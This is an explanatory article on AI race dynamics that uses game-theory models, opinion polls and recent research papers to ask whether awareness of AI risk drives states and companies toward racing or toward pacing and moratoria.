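# AI race dynamics: does wide awareness of AI risk lead to racing, sabotage and unilateral action, or to cooperation?

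## What is the worry about warning the world of AI risk?

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to develop advanced artificial intelligence first. Many AI researchers think such a race could end in catastrophe, especially if someone builds a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) and fails to control it. Katja Grace surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022. Her Time essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023) reports that nearly half saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. In May 2023 the chief executives of three leading developers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

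People who warn about AI risk mostly want restraint, such as slower work, binding rules or perhaps a treaty. Some of them have worried for over a decade that their warnings may have the opposite effect. A defence minister who learns that AI could overpower humanity might conclude that the country should get it first, or should sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds.

### The steps from warning to action

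The worry is easier to examine as a chain.

1. A warning about AI spreads among researchers, investors, officials and the public.
2. The people who hear it come to believe that AI is powerful, that it is dangerous, or both.
3. They form beliefs about what their rivals believe, and so about what those rivals will do.
4. They act. They may race, which here means developing AI as fast as possible, at the expense of safety, so that no rival beats them. They may turn to sabotage, and damage or delay a rival's project instead of improving their own. They may take unilateral action, a step with consequences for everyone that one actor takes without the others' consent. Or they may cooperate, for instance by pacing (holding the growth of AI capabilities to a rate that safety work can match) or by a moratorium, an agreed halt to a specified kind of AI development.

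Step 2 contains two beliefs that people conflate in ordinary talk of "AI risk". Awareness of power is the belief that advanced AI would give its owner great wealth or military advantage. Awareness of danger is the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that also harms its developer. A general who expects AI to decide the next war but trusts the engineers to keep it obedient is aware of the power but not of the danger.

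It is hard to warn people that AI is dangerous without also telling them that it is powerful. Anyone who accepts that "AI could take over the world" has learned that AI could be immensely capable. To understand the danger, they must also accept that the people who build it, including those on their own side, may be unable to control it, and this is easy to doubt. A listener can decide that careless foreigners might lose control of AI but that their own country's engineers would not, and come away from the warning convinced only that AI is worth having.

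### The prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and chicken

Step 3 matters because the best choice often depends on what the other side will do. Game theorists study such situations by writing down what each side gets from every combination of choices. The single set of invented numbers below is enough to show how a warning could help and how it could fail.

Two rivals each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whenever anyone races, there is a 10% chance that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case each side gets −20. Otherwise, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. A side that races alone therefore expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the rival that held back expects 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 20 = −11. If both race, the payoffs from winning and losing cancel out on average,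 so each side expects −0.1 × 20 = −2. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to "us" and the second is the rival's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
| **We race** | 7, −11 | −2, −2 |

Each actor does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −2 rather than −11 if the rival races. So both race and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

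Now suppose a warning convinces both sides that each would lose 200 in a disaster instead of 20, while the 10% chance of disaster and everything else stay the same. A side that races alone now expects 9 − 20 = −11, a side that stands by while its rival races expects −9 − 20 = −29, and each side expects −20 if both race.

| Trust game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −29, −11 |
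| **We race** | −11, −29 | −20, −20 |

Each side now prefers restraint if, and only if, it expects restraint from the other. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The change happens when the loss from disaster reaches 90, nine times the value of winning safely. This ratio, which measures how bad losing control would be, can be lower if disaster is more likely. At even odds of disaster, a ratio of one is enough.

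Awareness of danger can therefore make restraint stable, which is the best theoretical support for the hope behind the warnings. But the second table still has a bad equilibrium, in which both sides race because each expects the other to. With these numbers, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks there is at least a 45% chance that its rival will hold back too. If only one side believes the warning, its rival still acts on the first table and will certainly race. The side that believes the warning then does better by racing too, despite knowing the danger, because it gets −20 rather than −29.

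The two kinds of awareness create a further problem. Suppose the warning also raises the imagined prize tenfold, so that winning is worth 100 and losing costs 100, while the disaster stays at 200. Racing alone now brings 90 − 20 = 70, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, with higher stakes. In this model, the incentives depend on the ratio between the prize and the disaster, so a warning that inflates both in equal proportion doesn't change them.

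In the third game, the race itself creates most of the danger. The prize is again 10 and a disaster again costs 20, but two racers hurrying against each other raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 70%. If both race, the payoff is now −14, which is worse than letting the rival win.

| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
| **We race** | 7, −11 | −14, −14 |

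The game of Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one side races while the other gives way. Both sides fully understand the danger, but each has a reason to appear unconcerned, because its rival will expect the side that seems more frightened to swerve. A government whose citizens are visibly alarmed about AI would therefore be at a disadvantage.

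These are simple models in which two players each move once and agree on the odds. Models that also let each racer choose how carefully to work give more complicated answers about the effect of perceived danger. But even the simple models show that knowing people will be more afraid isn't enough to predict what they will do.

### The argument over publicity

*AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good), says that public leaders and intellectuals may hinder cooperation and sharpen conflict when they talk of a winner-take-all AI race. It describes such talk as a possible information hazard, a harm that comes from spreading true information. The page cites as sources for this view Brian Tomasik in 2013, Seth Baum in 2017, and Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh in 2018.

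The early exchanges on internet forums were blunter. Supporters of publicity called the worry weak. They argued that they were spreading awareness of AI's risks, not its capabilities, and that nobody had shown that alarm among government leaders leads to an arms race more often than to a treaty. Sceptics answered that the atomic scientists' warnings had not prevented the nuclear arms race, and that safety research could go ahead without the public understanding the problem. They also feared that governments would use public alarm as a pretext for taking away freedoms. Both camps more or less admitted that they did not have much evidence, but they disagreed about whether to favour publicity until there was more.

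Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest early account of how warning people about AI risk can backfire. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined someone trying to interest a friend in the risk by arguing that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it in haste could be dangerous. The friend will not care about the danger without first believing that AI could be so powerful, so the speaker starts there. But that point is also easier to understand, and the friend accepts only that, decides that the right people must build AI first, and goes off to help build it as fast as possible. Karnofsky describes this as adopting the "competition" frame (will the right or the wrong people build it?) over the "caution" frame (will we all lose through our own mistakes?).

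Karnofsky feared this most in governments, especially among national security officials, whose culture seemed to him preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and little interested in dangers that threaten every country at once. He thought that just calling AI dangerous would not solve the problem, because "dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important". He wanted people to hear that AI could harm those who build it, which gives even a selfish developer a reason to go slowly. He said he had seen the story of the friend play out in several significant cases. He was well placed to observe them, but he gave no examples, so nobody else can check his report.

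Later the same year, Grace criticized the framing of AI development as a competition. She argued that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person thinks of sprinting because Bob might sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. She also pointed out that whether Meta beats Microsoft matters little to most people but a great deal to the researchers and investors involved, and that talk of an arms race encourages them to pursue their own interests.

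Warnings about AI risk tell people that AI is both powerful and dangerous, and the worry is that the power is easier to understand and more profitable to act on. Investors and security officials, who are best placed to act, may be the least inclined to take in the danger, and nobody can withdraw a warning once it has set off a race. The reply is that companies already advertise AI's power with every product, while the danger goes unmentioned unless someone raises it. Silence would therefore leave governments to learn about the power without hearing about the danger. Karnofsky had misgivings about raising awareness but favored it on balance. Without any such efforts, he thought, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been working on the risks, which seemed worse.

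Much of this disagreement depends on how soon investors and governments would have noticed AI's potential without the warnings. If they would have overlooked it for another ten years, silence would have gained a good deal of time. If they would have noticed within months, silence would have gained almost no time, and the world would have lost whatever preparation the warnings made possible.

### How far awareness has spread

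By late 2026 it was too late to prevent public concern about AI by staying silent, at least in the United States. For the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In all five, more respondents were negative about AI than positive, although the wording affected their answers. The research organisation Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited respondents was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

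Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

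Concern about extinction is now widespread too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

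When pollsters ask Americans to choose between caution and competition on AI, large majorities choose caution. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety above staying at the forefront of AI, and 14% put staying at the forefront first. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported a similar split among registered voters nine months earlier, with eight in ten favouring careful development and two in ten favouring rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. These figures suggest that Karnofsky's friend is not typical, and that most Americans have taken the warning as a reason for caution.

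But Quinnipiac also asked which prospect worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, against 33% for AI agents acting on their own. People who fear what others might do with AI can still want their own side to have it first, so some of the 73% may be less aware of the danger from AI itself than that figure suggests. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* also shows that concern is spreading unevenly. The share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

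American opinion also doesn't represent opinion in the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. General feelings about AI are a poor guide to beliefs about catastrophe, but these results are a reason not to assume that a rival country's public is as worried as one's own.

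Respondents in all these polls could say that safety comes first without giving up a job, an investment or a military advantage for it, and their views on what the government should do don't show what they would do themselves. The polls also don't measure the beliefs of the few hundred people who decide how fast AI develops, which can differ sharply from the public's. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half of adults rated competition with China as highly important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted that President Donald Trump had resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. For the trust game, the most useful figure would be how likely leaders in Washington and Beijing think the other side would be to hold back if they did.

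## Does believing that a race is dangerous make racers slow down?

In the simple games above, fear turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game once a disaster was nine times as bad as winning was good. Those games left out that real rivals start from unequal positions, can't be sure that hurrying will win the race, and can change speed as they go. Since 2025, economists, philosophers and policy researchers have built models with some of these features. They disagree about whether fear slows a race, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a side that holds back alone makes anyone safer.

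### How afraid a racer has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues give the most hopeful answer in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough. In their model, two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. The model sets the value of a safe win at 1 and has five other parameters.

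- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that sees its rival win safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, has no upper limit. At C = 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much a head start or extra speed counts. The larger it is, the less either one helps.
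- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. A racer that wins therefore has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure that the authors based on surveys of AI researchers.

A state's expected payoff is then

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s is its own safety level and s′ is its rival's. Only the winner's safety matters. Two equal states that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1 this is a factor of about 4.5, which lifts its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

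The table shows one state's expected payoff at three levels of fear, for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | Race against a pausing rival | Pause against a racing rival | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If the cost is 1, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At 5, it does better by matching its rival's choice. At 10, it does better by pausing even if its rival races, though only slightly in that case.

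Setting these payoffs equal gives the two points at which a state changes its choice. Write q for the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^−B) × q − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C > sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues describe the possible outcomes as four "worlds", three of which appear in the example, where the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race (the world of preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, joint racing and joint pausing are both stable (the world of trust). Above 8.9, both states pause (safe harmony).

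The fourth world, subversion, arises only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose one state has a head start of 0.2, enough to give it an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. Under the formulas, both states race when the cost is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

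Uncertainty makes restraint easier because a state has less reason to risk a catastrophe for speed that may not win it the race. With σ = 0.2, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to only 68%, and the thresholds for equal states fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In this model, if both states pause, one of them still wins the race to superintelligence, without risk. Such a pause is closer to pacing development than to banning it indefinitely. This assumption makes joint restraint look more attractive than it would to a state that expected to get nothing from it.

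### What a warning changes besides fear

Roussel and colleagues go on to claim that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and that this makes a moratorium more likely. They cite an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. (Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter and campaigns for a prohibition of superintelligence.)

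These events are good evidence that concern had spread, but weaker evidence that states had moved closer to a moratorium. In the model, that depends on whether C, the perceived cost of losing control, has passed the thresholds, and a warning can raise the thresholds too. If people who hear that AI could overpower humanity conclude that the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy, their estimate of the winner's advantage, W, goes up. Raising W from 0.7 to 1 lifts the first threshold from about 0.8 to 1.6 and the second from about 5.9 to 8.9. Suppose a warning does this and also raises C from 1 to 1.5. Before the warning, C was above the first threshold, so the two states were in a trust game and could have agreed to pause. Afterwards, C is below the first threshold, so both states race even though they are more afraid.

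A confident warning can do the same by lowering σ, because someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is coming, and that the fastest developer will get it, is less uncertain than before. In the example, halving σ from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the first threshold and quadruples the second. Because C is measured relative to the prize, a warning that makes victory look more valuable also lowers C.

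However, a warning may raise people's estimates of how likely catastrophe is, as well as how bad it would be. If both states come to believe that a racing winner has a 30% chance of losing control instead of 15%, and racing gains them no more speed than before, the thresholds fall sharply, from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.1, which favours those who warn.

The claim therefore needs evidence that fear has grown faster than the perceived prize, which the letter and the declaration can't provide. The perceived prize also seems to have grown in those years. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, cites the White House's July 2025 action plan, titled *Winning the Race*, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks in order to win.

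### When only one side is alarmed

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost of losing control, C, and leave differing beliefs for future work. But each state decides by comparing its own C with the thresholds, so most of what happens when beliefs differ can already be worked out from the paper's formulas.

In the earlier example of two equal states, the thresholds were 1.6 and 8.9. If one government rates the harm from a catastrophe at 1, it will race whatever happens. An alarmed rival that rates the harm at 5 then races too, as the alarmed side did in the simple games. The rival would pause alone only if it rated the harm above 8.9. Pausing would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the careless side would then win most of the time.

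If the less worried government is at 3 instead of 1, and knows how frightened its rival is, both sides pause. The very frightened rival will pause regardless, and a government at 3 prefers to pause if its rival does, so the bad equilibrium of the trust game disappears. In this model, then, bringing the less worried side past the first threshold matters most. Frightening the more worried side further does almost nothing while its rival remains unconcerned.

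Companies face the same problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three AI labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Finishing the takeoff earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three.

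When the labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximized their joint profits would cut that research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If just one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring.

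Gan also separated two reasons for the speed. The prize favours the faster lab, and each lab bears only a third of the danger that its own research adds. If the prize no longer favoured the faster lab, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest continued but each lab counted the full danger from its own research, labs would still race, but the chance would fall to 33%.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at exactly that speed, so the simulation can't show that real labs are this heedless of danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest then explains less than half of the gap on average. The results are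 also very sensitive to the prize. Labs devote 8% of their computing power to research when the prize makes up a quarter of what they stand to gain, and 95%, the most the model allows, when it makes up three quarters. If a warning about AI's power convinces investors that the prize is larger, that alone could outweigh a lot of added fear.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more optimistic about what happens when one company slows down first. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the business that every surviving lab keeps. Rivals also slow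 down if the prize is large, but speed up if it is small. In the main scenario, a slight slowdown by one lab does not change its rivals' speed at all.

### Races that fear does not stop

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that, above a critical market size, firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and perhaps win. An executive could therefore fully believe a public warning about AI, call for regulation of the whole industry, and keep building as fast as before.

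In the RAND model, two countries choose between a careful and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Accelerating while the rival is careful raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If c is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, careful development by both becomes an equilibrium. In general, the threshold is c = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

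But joint acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large c becomes. Once its rival has accelerated, a careful country suffers the full loss c whatever it does, and it can still gain 2 by accelerating, so no amount of fear makes it stop alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, enough fear does end the race, because a cautious state might win and so prevent the disaster.

Abraham and colleagues also model countries that invest in repeated rounds until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 1, so that accelerating alone gains 2 − 1 = 1 if AGI arrives in the current round, while careful work earns 0.5 more in every round in which it doesn't. A country then does better by staying careful if the chance of arrival is 10% per round, but by accelerating if it is 50%. A warning that AGI is close can therefore start a race between countries that would have stayed careful if they had thought it was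 far off. If c is above 2, a nearer arrival instead gives countries more reason to stay careful.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and claims that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect at all. Tan's two players have already reached the endgame, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI or let the other do it. Let π be the chance that the AGI is safe, V its value, D the damage from a catastrophe and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

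leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected damage appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range of V between these thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. With I = 1 and an 80% chance of safety, the region runs from 1.25 to 3.75 when D is 10, and to 26.25 when D is 100.

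The region grows with the danger, but its lower limit, which triggers deployment, stays at 1.25. The players therefore deploy at the same point however much they fear the danger, although a larger D makes doing so more foolish.

Fear does speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. The damage then no longer cancels out, and leading brings an extra gain of D × (own safety − rival's safety), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%. At D = 5, the value AGI must reach before the player deploys it falls from 1.25 to about 0.63, so the player deploys sooner. At D = 10 it falls to zero, and the player would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to keep the rival from deploying first. This is a numerical example of the worry that people who hear a warning will think it is about other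 people's carelessness.

The conclusion depends entirely on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy at once, and that neither can use the time to make AGI safer. Tan accepts that a leader who can verify that its rival is still far from deployment has no need to hurry. As evidence for the model, Tan notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. That is consistent with the model, but it is equally consistent with the warnings having slowed a race that would otherwise have gone even faster.

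### Changing speed along the way

Companies can slow down, watch what a rival does, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, after the heads of several American AI companies had publicly supported pacing.

In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and it becomes no less likely as the gap grows. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's. A firm races when it moves at speed 1, and two firms level with safety pace when they advance together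 at speed g.

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ, the "effective hazard", averages the risk per unit of time along the racing path. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, and each step that the firms take together makes profits grow by α − β. So the firms compare the risk of racing with the extra growth it brings. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because its own capability falls behind and the rival's growth still hurts it. Racing against a racing rival therefore remains an equilibrium up to a higher level of risk, (1 − g)α.

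With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms can't sustain pacing, above 1 racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, and in between both are possible. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Relative to current profits, pacing for ever is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing for ever about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But if the rival is certain to race, a firm with a small lead that slows until the rival catches up gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing immediately. Pacing can hold if each firm paces as long as the other does and races for ever once the other stops pacing.

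Warnings can clearly help in this model, since anything that raises λ favours pacing. A larger prize again favours racing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 wherever capability is ahead of safety. If the firms come to believe that capability is more profitable, and α rises from 2 to 3, the cutoffs move to 1 and 1.5 and pacing collapses. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, with α back at 2, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. In Gan's model, which has no such agreement between labs, the labs went faster where better safety research made research safer, and this offset between 26% and 34% of the gain.

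The threat of retaliation deters a firm from racing only if its rival would notice in time. Companies often use their newest models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a lag, L, before a rival can see a new capability. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L, and its rival can then match its speed but can't catch up. With the constant hazard of 0.9, their formula makes cheating worth 0.345 when there is no lag and close to 0.417 when the lag is very long. Honest pacing is worth 0.40, so each firm does better by cheating once the lag exceeds about 0.6, measured in the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Both firms still prefer joint pacing. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the lag doesn't matter, because the danger alone keeps firms to the pace.

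### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in what happens to the danger when one side holds back and the other doesn't.

| Model | Danger when only one side holds back | Effect of very strong fear |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Unchanged | Joint restraint becomes stable, but so does joint racing |
| Tan | Unchanged, because the rival deploys anyway | None, or faster deployment if each side thinks itself safer |
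| Roussel and colleagues | Somewhat lower, because the cautious side may win | Each side eventually pauses even if the other races |
| Gan | Lower by the restrained lab's own contribution | Labs slow once the risk that delay removes outweighs the prize |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Lower until the rival catches up | Endless racing stops being an equilibrium |

RAND's model and Tan's use the same reasoning about shared damage but start at different times. In RAND's model, both countries can still choose to be careful, and fear helps them keep to that choice. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so fear can no longer keep both countries careful. A government that believes the race can no longer be stopped will reason as Tan's players do, even if its rival would have accepted a pause.

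The models also differ on what the two sides get if both hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, someone still wins, so a state that joins a moratorium could still lose, and a larger winner's advantage makes it less willing to join. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that nobody builds superintelligence during a pause. Under that assumption, the severity of losing does not affect the point at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. On this view, a moratorium that really stopped everyone would be easier to keep than one in which the contest quietly continued, though a state would still need to know that its rival had stopped.

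Most of these models also treat going first as an advantage, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that it need not be. Firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but they may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments. Fear of dangers that a company can observe and survive could therefore make every company want to go second. But going second doesn't protect a company from a catastrophe that neither company would survive.

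## Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms were tempted to cheat when capabilities were hidden, which suggests that rivals should disclose their capabilities to each other. But in the best-known early model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams may take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, or even about their own.

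### What the teams know

In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

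A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it is the same quantity as the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can catch the strongest by lowering its safety by a tenth of the scale. If µ is 5, most gaps between teams are too wide to close by cutting safety.

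Armstrong and colleagues worked out what n teams would do in three situations.

- With no information, a team doesn't know even its own capability. If it lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth es. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1.
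- With private information, a team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong teams are careful.
- With public information, every team knows every capability, and only the gap between the top two matters.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to not knowing their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

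To see what happens with public information, suppose the leader is Δ ahead of the second team and chooses a safety of s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it does, it wins and expects about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which its rival has no reason to overtake. If the gap Δ is at least e, the leader can choose full safety.

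Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, with µ = 2 and e = 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader divides the gap of 0.2 by e and chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried 0.6, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would give the rival a payoff of almost 0.4, more than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by holding back. If each team knew only its own capability, the leader would choose 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. If neither team knew any capability, even its own, both would choose full safety.

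Knowing more about rivals can also make a race safer. If the leader's capability is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability will worry about being beaten and choose a safety level of 0.4. If it can see that its rival is 0.5 behind, it will choose full safety.

The overall effect depends on how often each kind of pairing occurs. For µ = 2, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

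| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When skill matters a lot, public information about teams' capabilities tends to be more dangerous than private information. If capabilities are private, only weak teams gamble on safety, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. Private information is more dangerous when skill matters little and enmity is moderate. With two teams, and with the importance of skill (µ) and enmity (e) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

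Lower enmity makes a race safer or leaves the danger unchanged. Extra teams usually add danger, partly because they make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. The exception is a race where capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3% if capabilities are private, but raises it from 10% to 22% if they are public. Gan also found that each lab races harder when there are more labs, assuming that the number of labs doesn't itself change the total danger from a given research effort.

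Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams merge, or build trust by sharing technology. They also suggested that teams keep what they know secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, though they admitted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

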